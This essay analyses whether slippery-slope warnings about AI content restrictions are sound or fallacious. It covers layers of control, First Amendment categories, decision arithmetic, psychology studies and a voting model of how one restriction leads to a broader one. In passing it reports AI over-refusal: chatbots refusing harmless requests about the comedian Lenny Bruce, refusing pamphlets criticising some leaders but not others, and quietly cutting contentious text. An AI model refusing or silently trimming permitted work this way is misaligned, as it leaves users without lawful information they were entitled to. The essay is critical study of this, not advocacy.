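# Slippery-Slope Arguments About AI Content Restrictions: When They Are Sound and When They Are Fallacies

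## What restrictions are at issue, and what does the warning say?

AI content restrictions are rules and technical measures that stop an AI system or online service from producing or carrying some kind of content. Companies and governments have adopted many of them since chatbots became widely used in late 2022. Hardly anyone disputes some of these, such as a chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a bomb. But critics often warn that a modest restriction adopted for safety will grow into broad suppression of lawful opinion and fact. This is a slippery-slope argument. Someone making such an argument opposes a step that may be acceptable in itself because it makes a much worse later step more likely. These arguments can be sound or fallacious, and judging this one requires knowing what the restrictions are and exactly what critics claim.

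### Where the restrictions sit

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to continue a passage plausibly by training on huge quantities of text. The earliest way to restrict a model is to filter this text before training. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, describe how developers use keywords and automated classifiers to remove adult, unsafe or low-quality pages. A model cannot state a fact that was missing from its training text unless someone supplies it later.

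Developers next train the model's behaviour. They collect people's judgments of rival answers, or write out a list of principles, and adjust the model until it favours the answers they want and declines requests they don't want it to fulfil. The developer controls all of this. A declined request is called a refusal, or an over-refusal if the request was harmless. AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study by the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, in which Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. A user cannot tell from such a refusal which layer of control produced it. Sometimes a user cannot even tell that a refusal has happened. *Longitudinal Monitoring of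 LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) documents OpenAI's models moving from outright refusals towards "neutral" summaries and versions of a text with the contentious parts cut.

An AI company also writes a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with its product, and enforces it, for instance by closing accounts. According to *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, OpenAI's policy now warns users that the company may scan and review their conversations and possibly report them to the police.

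A safeguard classifier is a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs for banned content and blocks or reroutes them. Whoever runs the service controls it. LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026) reports that researchers watched one Chinese model, Yi-large, filter out critical content while it was still generating its answer. A system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the company places before every conversation, can also restrict content. Ball and Hackemann rate these run-time controls as cheap and easy to change but superficial, and filtering training data as very costly but fundamental. So a company that wanted to widen a restriction quickly would probably start with the classifier or the system prompt.

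Product settings determine which version of a service each user gets. Companies build these settings and sometimes let others control them. Meta and OpenAI, for example, have both announced parental controls for their chatbots. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, offers these controls as an alternative to banning chatbots.

Governments restrict AI content mostly by regulating the companies that provide it. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require output to reflect "socialist core values" and prohibit content that threatens national unity or state authority. American legislatures have less power to restrict content because the First Amendment protects free speech. FIRE reports that in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal court struck down California's statute on election deepfakes (realistic fabricated video, images or audio) for violating that amendment.

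### Danger, category and viewpoint

The layer at which a restriction applies shows who controls it, but its target matters at least as much. Some restrictions target danger, for example by blocking text that would help someone make a weapon. Others target a category of material, such as sexual images. Still others target a viewpoint, allowing one side of a political question and blocking the other.

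In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) applies American law's categories of speech restriction to AI. A viewpoint-based rule might forbid AI to make negative statements about the president while allowing praise, and courts almost never uphold such a rule. A content-based but viewpoint-neutral rule might forbid AI to discuss foreign policy at all, from any side. Courts apply "strict scrutiny" to such a rule, which places a heavy burden of justification on the government, and they usually strike the rule down. A content-neutral rule applies whatever the message, as with a public university's ban on language models in examinations. Courts often uphold these rules if they are narrowly tailored to a significant public interest and leave people other ample ways to communicate. Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, thinks this analysis applies whether or not AI has rights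 of its own, because the people who read its output have them. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Supreme Court recognised that American academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist who himself had no right to enter the country, although the government won the case on narrow grounds.

Some speech falls outside the scheme because the First Amendment does not protect it, whether a person or an AI produces it. Sunstein lists bribery, extortion, criminal solicitation, false commercial advertising, libel and child pornography, among others.

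The two sortings match only roughly. A rule against weapons help is content-based, since one has to read the answer to know whether it breaks the rule, but it is about as viewpoint-neutral as a rule can be, because it blocks the recipe for a nerve agent whatever the person asking thinks of chemical warfare. Sexual images are harder to classify than they look. Sunstein would treat a ban on deepfakes as content-neutral, because it depends on how someone made the image. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026), a law article on non-consensual sexual AI images and AI political misinformation, concludes that AI-generated content is protected speech and that none of the established exceptions for obscenity, hate speech or fighting words comfortably covers either problem.

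Rules against "hate speech" and "misinformation" are harder still to classify. They name a category, but their effect in practice depends a good deal on who decides which claims are hateful or false, and that decision can follow political lines. Sunstein makes a parallel point about subject-matter bans. If the government bans AI from discussing foreign policy in order to stop criticism of its own policy, he argues, courts should treat the ban as viewpoint discrimination.

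### Censorship by states and by companies

Censorship is the suppression of lawful opinion or information because of its subject or viewpoint. A state could escape this definition by outlawing dissent, so Ball and Hackemann use a standard that doesn't depend on national law. They count it as misuse to apply alignment methods (the techniques for making AI behave as its makers intend) in ways that violate internationally recognised rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information. Their second test, which is aimed at companies as well as states, is whether the control serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest the decisions.

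State censorship of AI is easiest to see in China, where the internet regulator reportedly requires each provider to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that its model must decline. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. As a company example, Ball and Hackemann cite Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence, and the model's tone soon shifted.

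Many cases fall between direct government censorship and a company's own moderation. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, though he filed no lawsuit. If OpenAI had changed the answer in response, the company would have suppressed it under pressure from the state. Legal scholars also use the term "collateral censorship" for cases where an intermediary suppresses lawful speech to avoid the risk of liability, without any official asking for that particular deletion. Governments can also shape foreign models without contacting anyone. Ball and Hackemann cite research finding that Western models censor their answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese state has so heavily shaped the text available for training.

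Calling a company's choice censorship does not make it illegal. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that a firm's choices about training data and guardrails are protected expression. On that view, the First Amendment protects a company's decisions about what its chatbot may say and stops American governments from dictating them.

### The warning in its makers' words

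The best-known statement of the warning comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he concedes that there is "no absolutist free speech position", because every country bans some content and nearly every society agrees on banning child pornography and incitement to violence. Any platform that produces speech will therefore have some restrictions. But he argues that "the slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". Once a framework exists for restricting even "egregiously terrible content", he says, government agencies and activist groups will demand "ever greater levels of censorship and suppression" of whatever they find threatening. His evidence is the preceding decade of social media, whose rules he watched develop at close hand.

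In this passage, Andreessen predicts only that people will demand broad censorship. For it to happen, somebody must also give in to those demands, and his evidence for that step is little more than the social media record. Fortune (2023) noted that he gave no specific example of censorship going too far in AI. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, agreed that every platform will have some restrictions but rejected the inference. He cited the Latin maxim *abusus non tollit usum* (the abuse of a thing is no argument against its use) and added that otherwise "we could have no laws at all". His reply works against the claim that the mere possibility of abuse settles the matter, but it is weaker against evidence that abuse is likely.

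Jacob Mchangama, who runs the think tank The Future of Free Speech, made a more careful argument with White in TIME in 2024. They accept that chatbots should not hand out blueprints for chemical or biological weapons or help create child pornography or non-consensual sexual images. They worry about the much vaguer idea of "harm" that AI companies apply. They asked ChatGPT and Gemini about the comedian Lenny Bruce, whose routines led to an obscenity conviction and, in 2003, a posthumous pardon. Both chatbots called him groundbreaking but refused to give examples of the material that made him so. Mchangama and White note that companies are building the same models into search engines, word processors and email, and they predict that regulators who focus mainly on harms will give those companies reason to keep their definitions broad. They warn that "ever more restrictive guardrails" may act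 as "digital osteoporosis" on human reasoning. They give a cause for this prediction and hedge it with "may".

Ball and Hackemann presented the main 2026 version of the warning at a leading machine-learning conference, as members of the field they were warning. They argue that each improvement in making models reliably refuse requests for bomb instructions also improves the means of making them refuse to discuss history or politics, and that a government that already has legal power over "harmful content" can stretch the term, perhaps in the name of national security. They ask for competition among models, better auditing, public education and more reflection by researchers, not an end to alignment research. Their strongest evidence comes from China, where the rules for generative AI included political prohibitions from the first draft. This shows how a censoring state will use the tools,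 but it is weak evidence that a narrow safety rule turns a non-censoring state into a censoring one.

A serious reply to the warning is that removing a safety restriction can also be a step towards state control. In 560 The Answer's *From oversight to coercion*, a philosopher who studies the rule of law and democracy argues that authoritarian control of technology often works without direct censorship, by discrediting protections so that both outside regulation and companies' voluntary limits look illegitimate. The example is the Trump administration, which has treated AI safety standards and user restrictions as ideological impositions, notably in its "Preventing Woke AI" order of July 2025. If this is right, people who call every guardrail censorship may help bring about state control. The reply does not refute the warning, since both slopes could exist at once, but it does mean that having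 no restriction carries risks of its own.

### The warning as numbered premises

Let 0 stand for the situation with no restriction of the kind in question, A for the modest first restriction, and B for the broad restriction that the critics fear. The warning then runs:

1. A may be acceptable, judged on its own.
2. B would be censorship, by a state or by companies, and much worse than 0.
3. Through some mechanism, adopting A makes legislators, officials or companies more likely to adopt B than they would be if A were never adopted.
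4. The harm of B, weighted by that increase in its probability, outweighs the good that A does.
5. So the people deciding should stay at 0.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The increase it mentions is the *added risk*, which is the probability of B if A is adopted minus the probability of B if A is not. By claiming "inevitability", Andreessen puts the first probability at 100 per cent, which is more than the argument needs, but he doesn't state the second, which leaves a gap. His concession also affects what 0 can mean. If every platform will have some restrictions, nobody can choose a world without any, and the choice is always whether to add one more.

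The proposed mechanisms differ. Andreessen points to organised pressure, Mchangama and White to the incentives that regulators create, and Ball and Hackemann to the existence of a ready-made tool. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, adds another possibility, the government's loosely limited power to punish AI companies. Each mechanism needs its own evidence, and whether any of them has widened AI companies' rules can be checked against the record.

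Two other objections are often called slippery-slope arguments. One is that A is bad in itself. The TechFreedom lawyers say that banning AI companions for minors, or AI-provided expert advice, is a content-based restriction that fails strict scrutiny. A critic writing for RealClearWire (2026) objects that a Senate bill would outlaw chatbots that, in the government's view, "encourage" or "promote" certain kinds of protected speech. If these critics are right, such laws are objectionable as soon as they pass, whatever happens next.

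The other objection is that A, as written, already restricts too much. For example, a chatbot that won't quote the late comedian Lenny Bruce is over-refusing. Sørensen reports a similar complaint in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, that Anthropic's recent limits on biological work have frustrated many people doing entirely legitimate research. The natural remedy is to redraft the rule or retrain the classifier, and someone can want that without objecting to a narrower version of A.

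One way to separate all this from the slippery-slope warning is to ask which objections would remain if someone could guarantee that A would never widen. Those objections are about A itself, and the rest are about the slope. Mchangama and White's essay contains both kinds, but its evidence is mostly about A itself. The two can be connected, because a vague A lets an official or a company restrict more speech without passing a new rule. But that is a claim about how restrictions spread, so it needs the same support as any other version of premise 3.

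## When is a slippery-slope argument a fallacy?

People who call the warning a fallacy are usually attacking premise 3, the claim that adopting A makes B more likely. Logicians took some time to settle on calling the argument a fallacy. Walton's *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (2015) traces it to Alfred Sidgwick, whose 1910 logic book called it the thin edge of the wedge. Monroe Beardsley's 1966 textbook listed it among informal fallacies, which are errors in an argument's content rather than its logical form, but by 1975 he had conceded that some slippery-slope arguments are good. Walton could not find the phrase "slippery slope fallacy" in any book from 1960 in Google's database, and it became common only in the 1990s.

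Jarrette and Daly's *Slippery Slope Arguments*, an open textbook chapter from the University of Arizona, gives the current classroom definition. It says that someone makes a slippery-slope argument by asserting that a step will "unavoidably" lead to bad outcomes without clear evidence of how or why. This definition includes two faults, false certainty and missing evidence. Andreessen's claim of inevitability has the first. But a critic can avoid both by claiming only that the bad outcome becomes more likely and giving evidence for that. Because the textbook defines every slippery-slope argument as faulty, it leaves no name for the careful ones.

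Trudy Govier compared several textbooks for *What's Wrong with Slippery Slope Arguments?* (1982) and found that they disagreed about what the error in slippery-slope arguments is. Govier distinguished four types of argument called slippery slopes and concluded that two of them need not involve a logical error. Walton (1992) held that a well-made slippery-slope argument can shift the burden of proof.

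### Competing definitions

Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), find three parts in every slippery-slope argument: a first step that seems acceptable, a later "danger case" that clearly isn't, and a process by which taking the first step makes the danger case more likely. The term "danger case" comes from Frederick Schauer, an American law professor. Under his 1985 definition, the person making the argument admits that the present case looks innocuous and can be distinguished in words from the danger case, but holds that allowing it will lead to the danger case or make it more likely.

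A slippery-slope argument predicts that a rule will lead to restrictions beyond what its wording already covers. A law that let a regulator block AI output "harmful to society" would cover criticism of the government as soon as it took effect, so it is too broad from the start. A law against step-by-step instructions for making nerve agents would not cover such criticism, so someone who opposes it because it could lead to censorship of dissent has to explain how legislators would get from one to the other.

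Judges and scholars do not always distinguish slippery-slope arguments from objections that the reason for a restriction is too broad. In 1978 a federal appeals court struck down an ordinance that the village of Skokie, Illinois, had used against a planned Nazi demonstration. The court reasoned that if a government could ban speech for inflicting "psychic trauma", it could also ban speech that causes anger, unrest or mere dispute. Rizzo and Whitman treat this as a slippery-slope argument, but it is at least partly an objection to breadth, because the village's reason for the ban would already have covered much of that other speech. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, writes on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that supporters of a restriction can respond by asking the court to uphold it for a narrower reason that wouldn't also justify the further one.

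Walton's definition is much more demanding. In his scheme, someone is considering a first action that would lead to a sequence of others, with "drivers" such as precedent or public acceptance pushing her along. The sequence includes a grey zone with no clear edges. She can stop before she reaches it, but at some unpredictable point inside it she loses control and goes on to a catastrophe. Walton's model case is a father who tells his daughter never to try heroin, because nobody knows in advance after which dose she won't be able to stop.

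Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, objects that addiction is a poor model for policy arguments. Unlike an addict taking another dose, a legislature that passes a second law has accepted a reason for doing so. Hinton also asks why anyone should fear the first step if it can still be reversed. He would reserve the term "slippery slope" for cases in which accepting A means giving up a principle needed to argue against B. That seems too narrow for this report, since a government could put a filter to a new use without anyone giving up a principle. Walton's scheme has a similar drawback because it requires a grey zone, and a government can widen a restriction in one jump.

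*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh 2003) uses the least demanding definition. It covers every situation in which adopting A, which you might like, makes it materially more probable that other people will adopt B, which you oppose. The path from A to B may be logical or psychological, gradual or sudden. Walton objects that this definition is too broad to separate slippery slopes from ordinary arguments about bad consequences. He takes one useful distinction, between predicting a side effect and predicting another decision, from the psychologists Corner, Hahn and Oaksford. Someone who opposes legal cannabis because it would cause lung disease is predicting a side effect, while someone who fears that legal heroin will follow is predicting another decision. Volokh's definition keeps that distinction, because his B is something people decide. Beyond that, a person choosing whether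 to adopt A needs to know how likely the bad result is, and what logicians call the argument matters little.

### Lines nobody can draw and lines nobody will hold

Slippery-slope arguments have a logical version and a causal one, and critics often switch between them. In the logical version, no principled line separates A from B, so anyone who accepts A must accept B. *Slippery Slope Arguments* (Jefferson, 2014) gives the example of John Keown's argument against voluntary euthanasia. Keown argues that a doctor who agrees to end a patient's life has already judged that the patient would be better off dead, and that this judgment would equally justify killing patients who cannot consent.

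If Keown is right about the principle, there is no need to predict anything. B is wrong and A rests on the same ground, so A is wrong today, even if nobody ever does B. For this reason Lister (2006), in *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope*, doesn't count the claim as a slippery-slope argument. The way to answer it is to show a relevant difference between A and B. For example, someone might argue that if a chatbot may withhold a nerve-agent recipe because information can be dangerous, it may withhold a political pamphlet for the same reason. But the recipe gives a would-be killer a capability, while the pamphlet works only by persuading people.

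A second logical form relies on vagueness. It holds that there is no real difference between general chemistry and weapons help, because each question is only slightly more specific than the last and nobody can say exactly where one turns into the other. This is the ancient paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, and philosophers widely agree that the inference is invalid. Jefferson compares it to speed limits. A limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might save as many lives as 30, so the choice of 30 is a little arbitrary, but it doesn't follow that 30 is no safer than 90.

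The causal version predicts that people will not hold a line even if a good one exists. Evidence can support or undermine this prediction. A post on The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, illustrates Schauer's view with the federal taxing power, which in theory would let Congress tax incomes at 100 per cent. The power does not lead to such a tax, because Congress has no incentive to impose one. The post also quotes Schauer's warning that many slippery-slope claims are "widely exaggerated".

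The logical version of the argument can still help make the causal version true. Lister imagines two judges, Anna and Bob, who treat each other's rulings as precedent. In a version of the case about speech, Anna upholds a ban on racial slurs on the principle that the state may forbid speech that causes grave distress. She is sure that this principle doesn't cover blasphemous cartoons. Bob thinks the principle is mistaken, but he is bound by it and thinks it plainly does cover the cartoons, so he upholds a ban on them too. The law ends up where neither judge wanted it because Bob accepted the argument, which Anna thought was bad, that the two cases are the same in principle.

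### The decision rule

Suppose, then, that A is good in itself, B is bad, and A makes B more likely. Rizzo and Whitman's simplest advice is to treat the two as a package and weigh the good against the bad. Write V for the net benefit of A taken alone and H for the harm of B, in the same units. Let p₁ be the probability of B if people adopt A, and p₀ the probability if they don't. On average, adopting A is worth V − p₁H and staying at 0 is worth −p₀H. Adopting A is therefore the worse choice when

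(p₁ − p₀) × H > V

A should be rejected when the added risk, meaning the amount A raises the probability of B, multiplied by the harm of B exceeds the net benefit of A. If, hypothetically, the net benefit is 10 and the harm is 200, the threshold is an added risk of 0.05 (10 divided by 200). An added risk of 0.03 gives an expected harm of 6, which is less than the benefit, but at 0.08 the expected harm is 16 and A should be rejected.

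It is easy to use p₁, the chance of B once A is in place, instead of the increase in that chance due to A. If B has a 0.30 chance of happening anyway and a 0.33 chance once A is in place, A adds 0.03. If the harm from B is 200, A adds an expected harm of 6, not the 66 that comes from multiplying 200 by 0.33. This matters for AI because the governments most likely to censor chatbots may be the ones that would have done so regardless of earlier safety rules, as China's rules suggest.

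The difference can also be negative, since Volokh notes that some mechanisms mean A makes B less likely. If AI companies' own ban on fake nude images of real people eased the pressure on legislators to pass a much broader law, that effect would count in favour of A. The risks of staying at 0 should therefore be weighed against the risks of moving to A.

Under this rule, a small added risk is enough to reject a measure with modest benefits. If A's benefit is 1 instead of 10, an added risk of just over 0.005 would justify rejecting it. Volokh reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. In *Slippery Slope June*, a series of posts on his blog, he suggests that in some areas people might presume against even small restrictions unless the benefits are great.

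A critic can also win the argument by making B sound worse. If the harm H is 10,000, an added risk of just over one in a thousand outweighs a benefit of 10, so the estimate of H needs as much scrutiny as the probability. Jefferson discusses a difficulty with estimating H that the philosopher Thomas Douglas has raised. If people will one day come to accept B, that is some evidence that B isn't so bad, much as growing support for interracial marriage was not a decline. Jefferson answers that critics usually fear that people who already hold different values will get their way, not that people's values will change. Most warnings about censorship are of that sort. Mchangama and White's worry that guardrails will weaken human reasoning is an exception, but if guardrails do weaken it, people's later approval of them would be poor evidence in their favour.

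### Long chains

Critics often present the slope as a series of events. Suppose an AI company blocks bomb instructions. Then (1) a regulator makes the block compulsory, (2) the legislature extends it to terrorist propaganda, (3) an agency interprets "propaganda" to include radical groups that break no law, (4) the courts accept that interpretation, and (5) officials use it against ordinary opposition parties. Each event may sound likely once the one before it has happened. But all five must occur for the slope to reach the final outcome this way, so their probabilities multiply. If each has a probability of 0.8, the chance of all five is about 0.33. At 0.5 each, it is about 0.03.

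A chain of likely steps can end in an unlikely result, so the result isn't inevitable, but the warning may still be sound. Suppose B would not happen without A. If A has a 0.33 probability of leading to B, and B's harm is 200, the expected harm is 66, far more than A's benefit of 10. With five steps at 0.5 each, the expected harm is about 6, and A is still worth adopting. With four such steps it is 12.5, and A is not. Nobody can count the steps in a political forecast that precisely, so when the expected harm and benefit are this close, the chain settles very little.

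Multiplying the probabilities along one chain also underestimates the probability of B when several routes lead to it, because B needs only one of them. Ten independent routes, each with a probability of 0.03, give B a probability of 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.26. A critic who has described one implausible chain may therefore still have a point. The routes have to be real, though. Volokh lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation, but says only two seem fairly plausible to him.

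The steps may also depend on one another, for example because they share a cause, so each step's probability should be estimated given that the earlier ones have happened. If the same election brings in the agency heads and judges who would take steps 3, 4 and 5, then steps 4 and 5 may be close to certain once step 3 occurs. If the first three steps each have a probability of 0.5 and the last two have a probability of 1, the probability of all five is 0.125, four times the probability for five independent steps at 0.5 each.

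### "We can always stop later"

The most common reply to the warning is that if B is bad, we can adopt A now and refuse B later. Rizzo and Whitman call this the automaton objection, because those who raise it accuse the critic of treating future decision-makers as machines that can't help doing wrong. Rizzo and Whitman answer that today's decision can change the advantages and drawbacks of tomorrow's, and can make later arguments easier to accept. Their main point is that "we" are many people, and no one of them controls where the discussion goes.

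Volokh similarly argues that we should ask whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw a line between A and B, not just whether we can draw one. The people who come to support B because of A needn't be a majority of the public. If 46 per cent of voters already want B, and seeing A in force persuades another 5 per cent, B passes even though the remaining 49 per cent still clearly see the difference between A and B.

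The reply has force in some conditions. Volokh concedes that slopes are unlikely in a simplified world where voters and legislators are fully rational, have unlimited time for politics, and have single-peaked preferences (each likes options less the further they are from a favourite). In that world, if B is unpopular today, it will be unpopular tomorrow, whether or not A passes. He thinks this is often a sensible first approximation. So someone who says "we can stop later" is estimating that p₁ will be hardly higher than p₀, and has to defend that estimate. It is easiest to defend when the body that decides on B also decided on A and still has the same members and interests. That is a lot to assume over ten years, because AI companies change their leaders and governments change hands.

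### Turning the argument on itself

In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001), the philosopher David Enoch uses the slippery-slope argument against the people who make it. Enoch argues that anyone who makes such an argument must believe that people are bad at keeping to certain distinctions. But people are also imperfect at telling good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones, so once they allow themselves the good ones, they will slide into using the bad ones. By the same reasoning, then, they should not use slippery-slope arguments at all.

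One answer is that the critic usually distrusts other people's ability to draw lines. Someone who fears what a future legislature will do with a filtering law can consistently trust her own judgment about which fears are reasonable. This answer works better for her than for the public, since Enoch worries about a whole society, including its bad reasoners, making a habit of slippery-slope arguments.

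Jefferson reports that Corner, Hahn and Oaksford concluded from their experiments that people can tell likely developments from unlikely ones. Participants found an argument more convincing the more similar its starting point was to its endpoint. Jefferson is less optimistic, because people judge similarity differently. For example, some opponents of gay marriage predicted marriage between species, and may have sincerely thought the two alike.

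Another reply to Enoch is to apply the decision rule to his own argument. The practice of using slippery-slope arguments sometimes stops people from adopting a bad measure and sometimes scares them off a good one. Enoch shows that the practice can do harm, but showing that the harm exceeds the benefit would take evidence about how often each happens, which everyone else also has to provide.

Other philosophers hold a milder form of his view. In *Living on a Slippery Slope* (2005), LaFollette accepts that causal versions can be cogent, but adds that they easily sway people even when the details are vague or missing, and that a better argument for the same point usually exists. Lister would not decide policy on slippery-slope grounds without good reason to think that nobody can remove the slope. This seems about right for AI restrictions, because people can often redraft a rule to make it harder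 to stretch.

### Who finds these arguments convincing?

Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch (2025) ran 15 studies on who accepts slippery-slope arguments. In most of them, people rated how logical a set of short arguments was. A typical argument was that a dieter who eats one cookie tonight will want ten tomorrow and will soon regain 15 pounds. The researchers excluded political subjects. In samples from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile, more conservative people rated the arguments as more logical. The average correlation was 0.24, so ideology accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in ratings. Political extremism made no consistent difference.

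The team also collected about 57,000 comments from four political communities on Reddit and had ChatGPT score each one for slippery-slope thinking from 0 to 2. Comments in the conservative communities scored slightly higher on average (0.47) than those in the liberal ones (0.40). The scores are rough, since ChatGPT gave the same score as human coders on only about two-thirds of a test sample.

Two of the experiments bear on why these arguments appeal to people. In one, half the participants read arguments with the middle step removed, for instance that if Dan spends an extra $5 today he will soon be broke, with no mention of his spending an extra $20 tomorrow. Participants gave the arguments higher ratings for logic when the middle step was included, and conservatives and liberals differed only on those versions. But adding an event to a story can't make it more probable. Participants were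 judging logic, not probability, so this pattern isn't strictly a mistake, but it does suggest that a chain of steps persuades by making the path easy to picture. In the other experiment, the researchers told some participants to think carefully and made them wait ten seconds before answering. Their average rating fell from 4.49 to 4.00 on a nine-point scale. The drop looked larger among conservatives, but the difference between conservatives and liberals was not statistically significant.

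In *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change* (2016), Haigh, Wood and Stewart had 45 psychology students read 24 such arguments, many on public questions such as euthanasia and drugs. On average, the students put the chance of the bad outcome at 0.18, and at 0.25 if the first step went ahead. Although they thought the outcome improbable either way, they took the arguments as strong signals that the speaker wanted the first step rejected, especially when the outcome was worse. This makes sense under the decision rule. If the harm is 200 and the benefit is 10, a 0.07 rise in probability adds 14 to the expected harm, which is more than the benefit. In a later experiment, readers found an argument more persuasive when they already knew that the speaker opposed the first step.

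These findings don't show whether a given warning is true. The students' 0.25 is their own belief, and no one checked it against events. Anderson and colleagues suggest that slippery-slope thinking may make small social changes seem "more disastrous than they are", but their studies recorded no outcomes, so the ratings can't show whether conservatives overestimate slippage or liberals underestimate it. Results about cookies and household budgets also don't carry over easily to regulators and AI companies. A person may accept the warning about AI on a hunch and be right, because its truth depends on what those regulators and companies do.

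Facts about the people who propose a restriction, however, can change the added risk itself. Volokh defends the rule of thumb that people should presume against even minor proposals from groups that also support much broader ones, unless the proposal is clearly very good. A group that already wants B will probably keep working for it after A passes, so the rule is more than an attack on motives. Jefferson likewise advises checking whether anyone is already lobbying for the next step, as health campaigners might lobby to restrict other fatty foods after a ban on trans fats. For an AI restriction, the sponsors' other bills and past demands are often public, and they are better evidence of where the slope leads than the opinions of the people who fear it.

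## How can one restriction lead to a broader one when nobody changes their mind?

Suppose the sponsors of A want B, but most voters don't. Volokh explains that B might still win after A passes, even if A changes nobody's opinions. Voters compare B with the law already in force, and adopting A changes that law. Some people who prefer 0 to B also prefer B to A, so once A has passed they are likely to vote for B.

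### When a compromise holds

Volokh's main example is a proposal to put video cameras on street lamps to fight crime. In version A, the police recycle the tapes every day and don't use face recognition. In version B, they archive the tapes and add face recognition, which would make it much easier to track the government's enemies. If 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want A and 30% want B, A's supporters can get A without it leading to B. They can vote with the B camp to install the cameras and then with the no-camera camp to block B, winning 70% of the vote each time.

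This works because everyone in the example has single-peaked preferences, so people at each extreme would rather settle for A than see the other extreme win.

A multi-peaked preference dips in the middle, because the voter likes both 0 and B better than A. She might think cameras are a waste of money but want the police to get full use of them once the money is spent. Egan (2014), in *Do Something Politics and Double Peaked Policy Preferences*, used national surveys to show that many Americans preferred both liberal and conservative alternatives to a moderate status quo, because they wanted the government to "do something". Such preferences were more common when events had raised concern about a problem and less common when people disagreed about the goal. His surveys were about moving left or right from current policy, so they don't show how common these preferences are on questions of speech.

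### The camera vote

To build his example, Volokh starts with what people would want if cameras cost nothing. In that case 20% would still oppose them, 20% would want limited use only and 60% would want full surveillance. He then supposes that 30% of the people in the last two groups object to the expense, which is 6% and 18% of all voters. He also assumes that any change in the law needs 55% of the vote, since a bill usually has to pass two chambers and get an executive's signature, and people tend to favour the status quo. The voters then divide like this:

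| Share | What they want | 0 to A | A to B | 0 to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | No cameras (20% on principle, 6% because of the expense) | No | No | No |
| 18% | No cameras because of the expense, but full use once the government has paid | No | Yes | No |
| 14% | Cameras with limited use only | Yes | No | No |
| 42% | Full surveillance, whatever it costs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total in favour** | | **56%** | **60%** | **42%** |

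A proposal for full surveillance gets 42% of the vote and fails. A proposal for limited cameras gets 56% and passes. A few years later, with the cameras already in place, someone proposes adding archiving and face recognition. The 18% who had opposed full surveillance only because of the expense now vote for the addition, so it passes with 60%.

The voters can't easily undo this. Before the cameras went up, 58% preferred no cameras to full surveillance, but 18 of those 58 points came from people who wanted to save money, and the government has already spent it. Only the 26% and the 14%, or 40% in all, would now vote to remove the cameras. The 14% who wanted limited use got the outcome they like least, and B could not have passed without their votes for A. If they had foreseen this, they could have voted against A and kept 0, but they could not have had A alone.

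The example depends on the 60% who wanted full surveillance all along and were held back only by the price. If instead 20% oppose cameras, 50% want limited use and 30% want full surveillance, and 30% of the last two groups again object to the expense, limited cameras still pass with 56% (35 plus 21), but the later proposal for full surveillance gets only 30%. The first vote is the same in both cases, so A's margin of victory doesn't show whether the slope exists. Someone who warns about this mechanism has to show that the people who will decide already want B, or would want it if it were cheap. Volokh suggests that a survey could sometimes settle this, and stresses that the figures are stylised and that the slope may not occur with others.

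### Four things a first step can pay for

Besides saving money, A can make information easier to get. Volokh finds two routes from gun registration to confiscation plausible, and both depend on the register. A government that wanted to confiscate guns could use the register to find their owners. Without it, the government would have to search every home, rely on informers or accept that many owners would ignore the law. The register could also make searches easier to justify legally. The Fourth Amendment forbids searching every house in a town for guns, but a judge might accept a registration record as sufficient reason for a warrant to search one house. Volokh notes that confiscation did follow registration in England, New York City and Australia, though he adds that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it.

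The remaining obstacle is inexperience. Some voters like the idea of a large school-voucher programme (public money that parents can spend at private schools) but doubt that the government could run one. If a small programme works, they lose that doubt, and the large one becomes easier to pass. If the small programme fails badly, voters may become more sceptical, which would make the large one less likely to pass.

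Once a government has paid for a tool, it can find new uses for it even if it promised not to. Volokh cites the law professor Peter Swire's example of Social Security numbers, which the government introduced with an assurance that they would not serve as national identity numbers. Once it had set up the system, using the numbers for other purposes became tempting. A physical or legal obstacle works better than a promise, which is easy to break. Volokh mentions buying cameras that are incompatible with the technology the broader policy needs, or a constitutional bar on that policy.

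### An invented AI version

Imagine a bill, A, that requires every AI company to run a system that logs and screens requests about biological weapons and reports the worrying ones to a government agency. A later bill, B, extends the system to political requests, such as asking for help with a leaflet that officials consider extremist. Suppose that, as with the cameras, 26% of voters want no such system, 18% object only to the expense and would want it to cover politics too once someone has paid for it, 14% want it to cover only biological weapons, and 42% want it to cover both. A single bill covering both from the start gets 42% and fails. But A passes with 56%, and B then passes with 60%.

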